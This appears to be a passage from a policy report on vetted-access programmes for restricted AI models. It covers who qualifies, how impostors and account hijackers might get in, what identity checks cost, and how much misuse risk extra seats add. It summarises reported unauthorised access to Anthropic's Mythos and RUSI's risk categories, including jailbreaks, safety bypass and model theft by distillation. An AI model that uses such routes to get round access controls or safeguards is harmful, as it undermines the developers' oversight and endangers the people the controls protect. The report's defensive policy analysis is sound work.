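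As of late November 2026, OpenAI reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol only for organisations with Red approval. Blue users got the standard safeguards on those models, though individuals approved for Blue could still get fewer refusals on older models such as GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic gives individuals more access, because its lowest tier is open to them and includes its newest Mythos model.

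OpenAI has stricter rules for individual accounts. Its set-up instructions require a paid plan, two secure sign-in methods and at least one physical security key, a small device that proves the user is present. The user can then no longer sign in with a password or recover the account by email. Someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently, which is a danger for a reporter who travels with all of them in one bag. OpenAI's identity check requires an original, unexpired ID from a supported country, which a journalist in exile may not have.

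Organisations also accept terms on use and liability. The participant addendum in OpenAI's *Be om Trusted Access for Cyber*, a Norwegian edition of the application form with its terms in English, lets a customer use the programme only for its own personnel and for approved defensive work. The customer must report any suspected unauthorised use immediately. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim because the customer broke the terms, and the usual limits on liability do not apply. Government bodies that cannot legally accept such a clause are exempt from it. This may help a court, but a small charity would have to accept unlimited liability to get access.

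OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that these checks will not prevent all misuse and that they work together with the models' other safeguards.

### Programmes for biology

Approval for cyber work does not remove Anthropic's biology safeguards. Researchers apply separately to the company's Life Sciences Verification Program, which, like the cyber programme, gives access to Mythos 5.2, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* described working with the US government on this programme too, and reported that the first participants had enrolled. Organisations can sign up through Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* for news about whether they may be eligible for either programme.

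OpenAI has several routes to access for biology research. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. A separate programme covers GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology model. Organisations that want to use the company's general models fill in a form called *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. They must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and must have a biology research purpose that matches their institution's mission. The form also asks about channels for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders, and a named person who watches for insider threats. An approved organisation has 24 hours to tell OpenAI about suspected misuse or unauthorised access.

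The requirement that the research match the institution's mission would exclude most newsrooms. A newspaper investigating whether a laboratory accident caused an outbreak has a good reason to ask detailed questions about a pathogen, but biology research is not its mission. A nonprofit that audits laboratory safety would fit better, because OpenAI's approved uses include biosafety, biosecurity and regulatory compliance. The newspaper could ask for help from a university department already in the programme, so that nobody new would need access to a model that answers dangerous biology questions.

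### Three applicants with the same phone

Suppose an activist thinks a government has put spyware on her phone. A nonprofit laboratory wants to examine the phone, a freelance reporter is investigating who was responsible, and a judge in a lawsuit has appointed an expert to study the phone. All three apply to Anthropic. The table shows how they would probably fare under the company's published rules.

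| Requirement | NGO laboratory | Freelance reporter | Court-appointed expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Meets it with registration details and an administrator's ID | Meets it with a valid photo ID | Meets it as an individual or through a firm |
| Security work | Meets it through malware analysis | Fails unless the reporter does technical analysis | Meets it |
| Red Team Access | Possible with a recent credit for finding a flaw, or with certified testers | Barred as an individual | Barred as an individual; a qualified firm may apply |
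| Work on somebody else's phone | Needs separate approval | No clear route | Needs separate approval, with awkward conditions |

The laboratory has the strongest case. Anthropic lists malware analysis under Defense Access and accepts nonprofits, so a registered group with decent account security should pass. It would need Red Team Access to rebuild the exploit that let the spyware in. Some laboratories could meet that tier's evidence requirement, since Apple has credited the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, with finding flaws that spyware companies used. But Anthropic intends the tier for teams whose core work is offensive security, and meeting the requirement does not guarantee approval. Background checks could also be difficult for a group that employs exiles, because the government they fled may hold their police records.

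The laboratory's main difficulty is that the phone belongs to the activist. A tier covers internal use, which means work on the applicant's own code, products and infrastructure. It also covers independent research that ends in reporting a flaw to the software's maker, so part of the laboratory's work might qualify. Telling an activist whether her phone is infected looks more like external use, which Anthropic defines as security work for customers. It is unclear from the rules whether somebody who pays nothing is a customer. A careful laboratory would assume that she is, because serving customers without approval is a ground for removal from the programme.

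The laboratory would need approval for a "managed service", in which its own staff would use Claude and the activist would receive a finished report without prompting the model or seeing its raw answers. This suits forensic work reasonably well. The laboratory would have to explain how the service runs, name a security contact and have an officer of the organisation sign off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, but the laboratory can apply only after it has joined a tier. If both reviews met their targets, it would wait about nine days before it could use the restricted model on the activist's phone. That is acceptable if the approval is in place before the activist calls, but slow if the laboratory applies only when she already needs her phone examined before a flight.

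The laboratory might find OpenAI's rule about the phone easier to meet. OpenAI allows work on systems that a user owns or has explicit permission to analyse, so the activist's consent should be enough to satisfy that rule. OpenAI also prohibits extending Daybreak to outside customers or "customer-facing workflows", and refers organisations that want to do so to a partner programme. A laboratory whose own staff do all the analysis could argue that the work remains internal, but it would be sensible to get OpenAI's agreement in writing.

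A reporter investigating spyware can pass Anthropic's identity check in minutes but may have little security work to list on the application. Interviewing victims and tracing the companies that sold the spyware would not qualify. A reporter who examines devices could apply for Defense Access as an independent researcher, but the approval would cover only that reporter's own work, and the managed-service form is designed for a company with an officer to sign it. A newspaper could apply as an organisation and give the reporter access under its approval. Anthropic does not let approval carry over between organisations, so each paper the reporter writes for would need its own. It would be simplest for the reporter to take any phones that need examining to a laboratory.

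The court's expert clearly does security work, but an expert who applies alone can get only Defense Access. Applying in its own name would not help the court, because Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. An expert with a small firm could apply for Red Team Access and then for approval as a managed service. Together, these steps would take at least three weeks at the target speeds. If the firm qualified for the lower tier, it could start with that while Anthropic considered the rest.

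The managed-service conditions are also hard to reconcile with court procedure. Anthropic does not allow the customer to see the model's raw output. But in US federal courts, any party can question a court-appointed expert under oath, and an opponent may reasonably ask which prompts the expert used and what the model answered. The expert might break Anthropic's terms by answering, but would weaken the evidence by refusing. Even if a judge sealed the transcripts, the expert would still need Anthropic's permission to hand them over, or an order that overrode the contract. The expert should settle with Anthropic what can be disclosed before starting the analysis.

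### No category for oversight, and no outside appeal

Anthropic could add a category for accountability work without creating a new programme. It already has separate evidence rules for in-house teams, established firms, small firms and government red teams. It could add a rule for forensic nonprofits, accept a judge's order appointing an expert as proof of the expert's purpose, and state that an unpaid beneficiary may receive a managed service. These changes would help a small number of specialists without requiring weaker identity or security checks.

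Neither company's published rules let a court or newspaper apply for an unreleased model on the grounds that the government already has it. Courts and newsrooms that want early access to a general model, and have no interest in malware or pathogens, therefore have nothing to apply for.

The rules also don't cover conflicts of interest. Axios observed in June that these programmes make AI companies a new centre of power in cybersecurity, because the companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. If a reporter who is investigating Anthropic applies for access, no published rule prevents the company from deciding the application itself. It may well decide fairly, but a rejected reporter would have no way to find out.

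The companies admit that errors will happen. In July Anthropic expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake and offered an appeal form, which went to the company itself. Under the December rules, applicants can reapply after seven days, but the rules do not mention an appeal. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI also apologises in the guide for a technical fault in verification. After fixing the fault, the company removed access from the affected individual accounts, and their owners had to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

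In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant reported passing the outside identity check but still being rejected by the programme. According to the applicant, support could neither find the reason nor pass the case to anyone else, and Anthropic's programme had admitted them at once. A single complaint can't show how often this happens, but it is consistent with the limits OpenAI places on its support staff.

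Both companies can also end access on their own authority. OpenAI's participant terms are broader, allowing "any action it deems necessary, in its sole discretion" to protect its services or business, including suspension without a refund. Anthropic can withdraw access for activity that violates its policies, but it decides itself whether a violation has occurred. Fast suspension makes sense when a criminal may control an account. However, neither company's published rules give a suspended user a deadline for a decision or a hearing before anyone outside the company. A laboratory could therefore lose its tools halfway through a case and be able to ask only the company that removed them to restore access.

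## Impersonation of journalists, researchers and NGOs

A programme that gives journalists, researchers and campaign groups access to a restricted model will attract impostors, who might invent an organisation, steal the identity of a real person or group, or hijack a real organisation's account. Other applicants have genuine credentials but hide what they want the model for. A check that stops one of these deceptions may not stop another.

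As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of anyone using a false identity to enter an AI company's vetted access programme. This is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI's cyber programme dates from February 2026 and a successful impostor would look like any other approved user. People using false identities have already deceived editors, activists, employers and technology companies.

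### Invented organisations and people

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had closed. In one, Iranian operators posed as seven fake journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under the seven names in about a dozen outlets, most of them small or midsize. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

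A function test based on published work would probably admit all seven personas, because their articles went back more than a year and an editor could truthfully confirm running them. To catch such a persona, a gatekeeper would have to look for someone who had met the reporter in person. Honest freelancers who work remotely might also struggle to pass that check.

The other campaign was Russian and included a supposed research body, the Social Research Center, which published on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Russian operatives appeared to control it through a made-up person. They hired local people who, OpenAI believes, did the research in good faith without knowing whom they worked for, and much of what the centre published was their original work. A gatekeeper who interviewed the staff would have met sincere researchers with real findings. To expose the centre, the gatekeeper would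 probably have had to ask who controlled and funded it.

Some affiliations are easier to check. In August 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* reported that Russian users had promoted a think tank called the International Burke Institute, and that researchers said it had falsely claimed them as affiliates. The institute said it "strongly rejects" an account in *Le Monde* linking it to foreign information operations (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). Whoever is right, a gatekeeper could email a few of the researchers the institute lists and ask whether they are affiliated with it.

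Private clients pay for invented identities as well. Ronan Farrow reported in *The New Yorker* in 2017 that an operative of Black Cube, an Israeli private intelligence firm working for the film producer Harvey Weinstein, had befriended one of his accusers. The operative posed as a women's-rights advocate at a London investment firm that did not exist.

### Stolen identities

State hackers have posed as reporters and scholars for years. *North Korea Using Social Engineering to Enable Hacking of Think Tanks* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and other American and South Korean agencies, describes the practice. According to its one-page summary, the hackers asked for interviews, offered to pay for research papers or sent a document to review. *Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting Personal Accounts to Support Operations* (2024), an advisory from the FBI and other American and British agencies, covers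 hackers working for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Their targets included journalists, activists and senior think-tank staff. CyberMaterial, a cybersecurity news site, lists journalists among the identities the hackers assumed.

The practice continued in 2026. In September, Britain, the United States and the Netherlands warned about Iranian hackers who had victims in all three countries and often posed as a known contact or as technical support (Martin, *Iranian cyber spies used fake MRI scan results*, 2026). In August, North Korea's Kimsuky group used genuine details of a conference in Seoul to invite a Ukrainian security expert to speak there. Most of the attacks that researchers observed in that campaign failed (Antoniuk, *North Korean hackers target Ukrainian experts for possible intelligence on Russia's war*, 2026).

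People who work on AI policy are now targets too. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes emails from July 2026 in which hackers aligned with China posed as prominent economists and AI experts, including Lynne Parker, a former White House science official. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) reported fewer than ten targets. One of them, Alex Engler, who heads a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the invitation seemed "slightly, nebulously off". He asked others in the field and found that it was fake.

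A much larger campaign used the name of the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which had published an investigation into how Beijing pursues its critics abroad. *Tall Tales*, a Citizen Lab report (Brown, Scott and colleagues, 2026), traced more than 100 web domains that the attackers had used against dozens of people in civil society over nine months. The attackers posed as ICIJ reporters and copied its web pages. They also sent an email from a "Human Rights Research Institute", a crude invention that shows no sign of having existed. A Tibetan activist received a nearly identical email from the same address, but it named a different organisation. That email contained three different people's names, which the researchers suspect was an AI error.

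Two of the targets did check, but their checks could not have exposed the impostor. An employee of the Uyghur Human Rights Project, approached on a messaging app, asked the supposed reporter to send an email as verification, and the attackers sent one. Mehmet Tohti, a Uyghur-Canadian activist, looked up the film company named in a link. The company was real, but the link had no connection with it, and he became suspicious only when the page asked for his Google password.

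Nearly all these impostors wanted passwords or information from their targets, not approval from an AI company, so the cases are poor evidence of whether a false reporter would pass a passport check. They do show that several governments already have people who can keep up such an identity for months, and that the groups most likely to receive access as overseers already face attempts to steal their accounts.

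### Hijacked accounts

An intruder who takes over the account of an approved newsroom or laboratory does not need to apply for access. Two-step login offers only partial protection. Citizen Lab reports that in May 2025 an attacker posing as a US State Department employee persuaded Keir Giles, an expert on the Russian military, to create and hand over special passwords that bypassed two-step login. Brown and colleagues found that one of the two groups they studied could relay some one-time login codes from its victims. The other tricked people into granting an outside app access to their email, and that access lasted even after a password change.

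Governments can also hire hackers. Access Now's *Espionage for repression* documents how hired hackers targeted two Egyptian journalists and government critics in 2023 and 2024. Brown and colleagues note that leaked papers from I-Soon, a Chinese contractor, showed a price of about $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry. At such prices, stealing a small charity's login may well be cheaper than setting up a fake charity that could pass a review.

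Hackers have also impersonated official bodies to obtain user data. American technology companies may hand over such data without a court order when police declare an emergency. Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who sent forged emergency requests in mid-2021. Some of the requests came from hacked police email accounts, so the sender's address was genuine. In November 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were still using hacked government accounts in this way.

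An email from a court's own domain is therefore insufficient proof that the court itself is applying for a restricted model. The emergency procedure also helped the forgers because it skipped the slower legal review. A programme that offered spyware analysts a fast track for urgent cases would have a similar weakness unless it had vetted their laboratory beforehand.

### Genuine credentials and a hidden purpose

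The data behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal came from a real academic. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality quiz on Facebook in 2014, which he presented as research. About 270,000 people installed it. Facebook's rules at the time also let apps collect data about their users' friends, so the quiz gathered data on up to 87 million people. Kogan's company passed data to the parent company of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

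Facebook accused Kogan of lying about the app's purpose. Kogan replied that its terms had allowed commercial use and that Facebook had never objected. On either account, checking his identity or his university post would have found nothing wrong. The failure came afterwards, when Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015 and demanded that the companies delete the data, but accepted their written assurances that they had done so. The public learned the scale of the transfer in March 2018.

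Journalists can have hidden clients too. Rob Moore, a former television producer, spent four years among anti-asbestos campaigners, telling them he was making a documentary. He was working for K2 Intelligence, a corporate investigations firm, which paid the campaigners damages in 2018 after they sued. Moore would have passed most checks that he was a journalist, because his name and his television career were real.

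A dishonest applicant for a restricted model might be a forensic laboratory that analyses spyware for activists while selling the flaws it finds to a government, or a reporter paid by a company that wants a rival's systems examined. A gatekeeper can ask applicants about their clients and funding, but mostly has to judge them by what they do after getting access.

### Matching the check to the deception

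The table shows which checks are likely to work against each deception. The judgements draw on the cases above, and no one has tested them in an AI company's programme.

| Deception | Checks likely to help | Evidence likely to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Invented organisation | Registry look-up; people who have met its staff; questions about who controls it | A website, or articles under the applicant's name |
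| Stolen identity | A call to a number found independently; asking the person's colleagues | A registry entry, since the real person or group exists |
| Hijacked account | Hardware login keys; confirmation through a second channel | An email from the organisation's own domain |
| Genuine credential, hidden purpose | Repeat checks on funding and use | Any proof of identity at entry |

A registry look-up takes little effort and would have caught the Human Rights Research Institute. It would do little to stop a patient state, which can register a company or charity as easily as anyone else. Requiring registration would also wrongly exclude groups with good reasons not to register with the government they criticise.

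A call-back works only if the gatekeeper finds the number without the applicant's help. The ICIJ impostors changed the contact address on their copy of the ICIJ's website, so anyone who used that page to check would have written to the attackers. A gatekeeper should use a number from an old printed directory, a court's official listing or earlier correspondence. This takes a few minutes for a newspaper, but an exile who changes numbers for safety may have no independently listed number.

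Peer vouching exposed the false Lynne Parker, and it suits small fields such as spyware forensics, where most specialists know each other. It works less well for newcomers and for people an established group dislikes. A referee may also vouch honestly for a front organisation without knowing it is one, as the Social Research Center's own staff might have done. Two referees from separate organisations who have each worked with the applicant in person would be better evidence than ten who know the applicant only online.

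Hardware keys address a narrower problem, fake login pages. The key checks the address of the site requesting a login and gives a fake site nothing useful, even if the user is completely fooled. Individual accounts in OpenAI's programme already require a key, and Anthropic is about to require a comparable sign-in method. A key does not stop a user from granting access to a malicious app, and it proves only that the person signing in holds the key.

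After approval, an organisation can lose its independence, hire a dishonest employee or change owners. An annual review of control, funding and named users would catch some of these changes, but each review also gives the gatekeeper another chance to punish a critic. Asking every organisation the same factual questions on a fixed date would limit that danger.

### Forged documents and generated faces

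Online identity checks usually compare a photograph of a document with a selfie, and both are now easier to fake. In February 2024, the technology news site 404 Media reported on a service that charged $15 for a convincing picture of a false identity document. A reporter used one to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check.

People were poor at checking identity by face even before AI. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), trained officers compared live people with photographs on cards and accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022), 315 people tried to tell generated faces from real ones and were right 48.2 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The generators in that experiment are several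 years old, and there is no reason to think that people are better at spotting faces from newer ones.

Software can help detect fakes, but it is less accurate on fakes unlike those it has learned from. Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested open-source detectors on fakes that circulated online in 2024 and reported the results in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. The detectors scored 45 to 50 per cent lower than in older tests on a standard measure of how well they separate real material from fake. Commercial detectors did better, but still worse than human forensic analysts.

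Remote identity checks also reject some genuine users. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues tested five products on 3,991 people in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (2024). One product treated demographic groups evenly but rejected about 10.5 per cent of genuine users, plus or minus 4.5 points. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published comparable figures for its programme.

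Reading the chip in a modern passport is a stronger check than photographing the page, because the issuing state digitally signs the chip's data and an image generator can't forge that signature. The check protects better against criminals than against intelligence services that run false journalists, because a state can issue a genuine passport in a false name.

Stolen identities also weaken background checks, which Anthropic requires for its higher cyber tiers. In 2024 the American security company KnowBe4 hired a software engineer who had passed four video interviews and a background check. The engineer was a North Korean using a real American's stolen identity and an altered photograph, and the company found out when his new laptop began loading malware. The background check was clean because the American had done nothing wrong. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud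 Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* reported that such workers had spread to other kinds of remote job. An honest newsroom or charity that hires remotely could therefore give one of its seats to an impostor.

### The cost of a stricter check

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme and 20 of them are impostors. A check that catches 95 per cent of impostors and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of genuine applicants stops 19 impostors, lets one in and turns away 98 genuine applicants. About five in six of the 117 people rejected are genuine, so a rejection is poor evidence of dishonesty. If AI companies shared lists of rejected applicants, they would cast suspicion mostly on genuine people.

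The next table compares this check with a looser and a stricter one. All the rates are invented. The last column shows how many more genuine applicants are turned away for each additional impostor stopped, compared with the row above.

| Check | Impostors caught | Genuine applicants rejected | Impostors admitted | Genuine people turned away | Extra genuine people turned away per extra impostor stopped |
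|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80% | 3% | 4 | 29 | – |
| Middle | 95% | 10% | 1 | 98 | 23 |
| Strict | 99% | 25% | 0.2 on average | 245 | 184 |

As the check gets stricter, it turns away more genuine applicants for each impostor it catches, because few impostors remain while many genuine applicants could still be rejected. Whether the strict check is justified depends, as with the definition of a journalist, on how much damage one wrongly admitted user could do.

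The example assumes that everybody applies once, but Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. If an impostor changed the story each time and each attempt had an independent 95 per cent chance of failing, ten attempts would give a 40 per cent chance of getting in. The real chance should be lower if the company links repeated attempts by the same person. Retrying helps many honest applicants less, because a problem such as an expired passport will get them rejected each time.

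Many warning signs of an impostor are also common among small or threatened organisations. The American and South Korean advisory's summary warns people to be suspicious of official email from Google, Yahoo or Outlook addresses, but many freelancers and local groups have no other kind of address. The Russian and Iranian operators used virtual private networks to hide their location, and many journalists who fear surveillance do the same. An exile's name may appear inconsistent because officials in two countries spelled it differently. A court or a national newspaper rarely has any of these problems.

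A second check of a different kind can let in many of the genuine applicants whom the first check rejected, at less risk than loosening the first. Suppose staff telephone the referees of all 117 rejected applicants and clear 80 of the 98 genuine ones and one of the 19 impostors. The programme then turns away 18 genuine people instead of 98, and admits two impostors instead of one. At an hour per applicant, the calls would take one employee about three weeks.

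## How much misuse and leakage risk the extra recipients add

Even careful checks will let through a few impostors, thieves and dishonest applicants. The damage depends on how many people have access, how often something goes wrong, and how much more an attacker can do with a restricted model than without one. Nobody has published reliable figures for most of these, but an estimate with invented numbers is still useful because it shows which quantities matter most.

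### The parts of the estimate

The extra harm in a year is roughly:

*seats × yearly chance of an incident per seat × (share of harmful requests allowed × harm with full help from the model − harm the attacker could do anyway)*

An incident occurs when an outsider takes over a seat or its holder misuses it. The term in brackets cannot fall below zero, because an attacker with a better tool elsewhere will use that tool instead.

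Suppose a programme gives 500 seats to courts, newsrooms and civil-society groups (all numbers here are illustrative). If each seat has a 0.5 per cent chance of an incident per year, the programme can expect 2.5 incidents a year. An attacker would do $10 million of damage if the model helped with every request. The company has relaxed the cyber safeguards, but the model still refuses a fifth of harmful requests, which reduces the damage to $8 million. The same attacker would have done $3 million of damage with public or downloadable models. Each incident therefore adds $5 million of damage, and the 500 seats add an expected $12.5 million a year.

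If the safeguards let through 40 per cent of harmful requests instead of 80, the damage per incident would be $4 million, only $1 million more than the attacker could do anyway. The yearly total would fall to $2.5 million. Halving the share of requests that get through cuts the extra harm by four-fifths, while halving the number of seats only halves it. The choice of access tier can therefore matter more than the number of recipients. The tiers differ greatly in practice, as OpenAI's comparison of Blue and Red access showed.

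The share of requests allowed is a crude measure of misuse risk, because a single refusal may stop an attack if it blocks a step the attacker can't do alone, or make no difference if the attacker can rephrase the question.

### Two ways to count the same incidents

If each seat has a 0.5 per cent chance of an incident in a year, and incidents at different seats are independent, the chance of at least one incident is about 12 per cent for 25 seats (1 − 0.995²⁵) and about 92 per cent for 500. Whoever runs a 500-seat programme should expect an incident in the first year and decide beforehand who will suspend the account and warn any victims.

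Suppose 15,000 other people already use the same model, as they would if 200 organisations each filled the 75 seats Anthropic allows in its Red Team tier. At the same rate, they would have 75 incidents a year. Another 500 users would raise that to 77.5, or by about 3 per cent. If the incident rate among the new users were five times as high, they would add 12.5 incidents a year, or about 17 per cent.

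Both calculations are correct. The 92 per cent is the chance that something will go wrong among the overseers, and the 3 per cent is how much admitting them would raise the expected total number of attacks. A company that looked only at the 92 per cent could turn away every newspaper while adding thousands of equally risky corporate seats. Campaigners could use the 3 per cent alone to justify admitting almost any new group, because each would be small beside the existing users. But 2.5 extra attacks do the same damage whether there are 75 others or none, so the company has to weigh that harm against the good that overseers would do with the model.

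The better figure also depends on whether each additional compromised account adds to the harm. A criminal who takes over two accounts can attack more hospitals than a criminal with one, while an intelligence service that wants to study the model needs only one account. With 15,000 users at these rates, at least one incident a year is already almost certain, so another 500 users barely change the chance that a spy gets in. But if the company built a version solely for overseers, their accounts would be the only way in, and 92 per cent would be the right figure.

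The risks to seats within one organisation are linked, because its users share an administrator and a sign-in system. Suppose the 500 seats belong to 20 organisations, each with a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of losing all 25 of its seats at once. The programme still loses 2.5 seats a year on average. The chance of any incident in a year falls to about 10 per cent, but each incident involves 25 seats. Separate organisations can also fail together, since a single hacking campaign may target dozens of them.

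### Reported leaks of Mythos

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and documents it had seen. According to The Next Web, the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, and had apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models.

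Bloomberg also reported that one member was an Anthropic contractor, and that the group knew about the company's past practices from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training startup. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, repeats these details and adds that the group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

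David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. The 92 per cent estimate rests on the same reasoning. But at 0.5 per cent per seat per year, 2,000 seats would have only about a 3 per cent chance of an incident on the first day. One case can't settle the true rate. The reported route was through a contractor on Anthropic's side rather than an approved company's seat. The estimate leaves out this kind of leak, and giving seats to newsrooms would not make it more likely.

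The reports about China are harder to interpret. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 13 June 2026) cited one anonymous source who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group this was or how it had gained access. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) later said the concern was about Mythos 5. An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its discussions with the company about the export controls imposed on 12 June.

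*Wired* then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic to revoke access for SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, over alleged ties to China. Anthropic had approved the carrier in early June and complied with the request immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom said it had no ties to China. Its annual report showed about $1.9 million of Chinese revenue in 2024 and seven employees there, though other companies in its parent group have much larger interests in the country. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* relays a *Washington Post* account from two anonymous officials. They said Anthropic had sent the government a list of 111 organisations and later added 50 without promptly telling it, and that officials found the suspected links while checking the additions.

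SK Telecom may or may not be the "China-linked group" in the first report. There is no public evidence that it misused Mythos or passed it to anyone. The episode shows that a government can lose confidence in an approved recipient, but it should not count as a leak in estimates of how often leaks happen.

### Whether newsrooms and charities are easier to hack

The 17 per cent increase assumes that overseers' seats are five times as exposed as companies' seats. General surveys do not support so large a gap. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43 per cent of businesses and 28 per cent of charities reported a breach or attack in the previous year. Size may explain much of the difference. *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, a summary for firms in Northern Ireland, gives 42 per cent for the smallest businesses and 69 per cent for large ones. In the previous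 year's survey, 64 per cent of high-income charities reported a breach or attack, close to the 67 per cent for medium-sized businesses, according to Cyber Exchange's *Government publishes annual cyber security breaches survey*.

The survey counts only incidents that organisations noticed and were willing to report, and a charity with no technical staff probably notices fewer. The headline figures also do not separate newsrooms from other businesses, or groups that document torture from other charities.

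The best-known figures on attacks against civil society come from Cloudflare, a web security company that protects many nonprofits and independent media for free. Cloudflare's *Celebrating 11 years of Project Galileo’s global impact* reports 108.9 billion blocked threats against these groups in the eleven months to March 2025. About 97 billion of them targeted 315 news organisations. The total in the following year's report was 38.5 billion, across a programme covering more than 3,400 organisations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare blocked 38.5 billion attacks on civil society groups* (2026).

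These numbers are weak evidence of how often accounts are stolen. Cloudflare (2026) classified 81.7 per cent of the malicious traffic as denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with requests until it stops working but do not give the attacker a login. One eight-day flood against Tech4Peace, an Iraqi digital-rights group, involved 2.6 billion requests, equal to about 7 per cent of the year's total. The total also fell by nearly two-thirds from one report to the next, but that does not show that these groups had become three times safer.

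Ordinary criminals steal AI accounts from anyone. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes thieves who hijack accounts and resell them. One software architect received a bill for $25,000 of usage he had not authorised, and an organisation received one for nearly $1 million. An account with access to a restricted model would presumably sell for more than an ordinary one.

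Okta, the sign-in company where Kirk works, also examined a collection of data that malware had stolen from people's computers. When released in August 2026, the collection contained 1,843 unexpired login tokens. A token keeps someone signed in after they have proved who they are, so a thief who copies it may not need the password or the security key. Okta sells protection against such theft, but the weakness is real and affects banks as well as newspapers.

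A court or national newspaper with a competent technical department is probably about as exposed as a medium-sized company. An exile group that a foreign government is already trying to hack may well be five or more times as exposed. No survey measures this difference, so a programme would do better to assess each applicant's security than to apply one multiplier to all journalists or charities.

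### RUSI's framework

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has mapped the risks of letting outsiders work with closed AI models. For Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, the outsiders are independent evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities. The work drew on 39 experts and three workshops, and Google supported it. Most of its seven categories of risk correspond to a part of the estimate:

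- **Credential compromise**, **access persistence** and **accidental exposure** affect the chance of an incident. An attacker steals a login, an account stays open after its holder should have lost it, or somebody reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass** affects the share of harmful requests that get through, because the user tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards.
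- **Model theft**, **capability reconstruction** and **model manipulation** mean copying the model, learning enough about how it was made to build a similar one, or altering it. One success can cause harm far beyond a single seat.

Hurel and her co-authors treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real damage, as an outcome of the other risks. In their Access–Risk Matrix, they rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps but is not the main route, and "low" that it contributes little or only indirectly. The table shows part of the matrix.

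| Type of access | Model theft | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading answers | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internal parts | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internal parts | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |

Overseers only need to send prompts and read answers, which Hurel and colleagues place among the least risky types of access overall. Model theft is still a medium risk because distillation, which means training another model to imitate the original, requires only the original's answers. Distillation is much slower than taking the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model, weights included, to approved researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on a public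 file-sharing network. A newsroom that uses a model only through the company's servers can't leak it that way.

The matrix is less useful for deciding whether to remove safeguards. It rates safety bypass as a high risk of prompt access, but a user whose version has no cyber filter does not need to bypass one. The ratings also leave out how many people have access and what an attacker could do with other tools. The RUSI paper describes them as indicative and open to change, so it would be wrong to multiply them as if they were probabilities.

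### What containment changes

Containment measures limit what a user, or a thief with the user's login, can do with a seat. Hurel and colleagues list several that would suit overseers, including workspaces that block data export, connections restricted to one task, usage limits, and logins that expire automatically. The researchers assign responsibility for every technical measure to the developer, which is sensible when the recipient is a small charity. The next table applies four measures to the earlier example of 500 seats, using invented figures for their effects.

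| Measure | Assumed effect | Extra harm per year |
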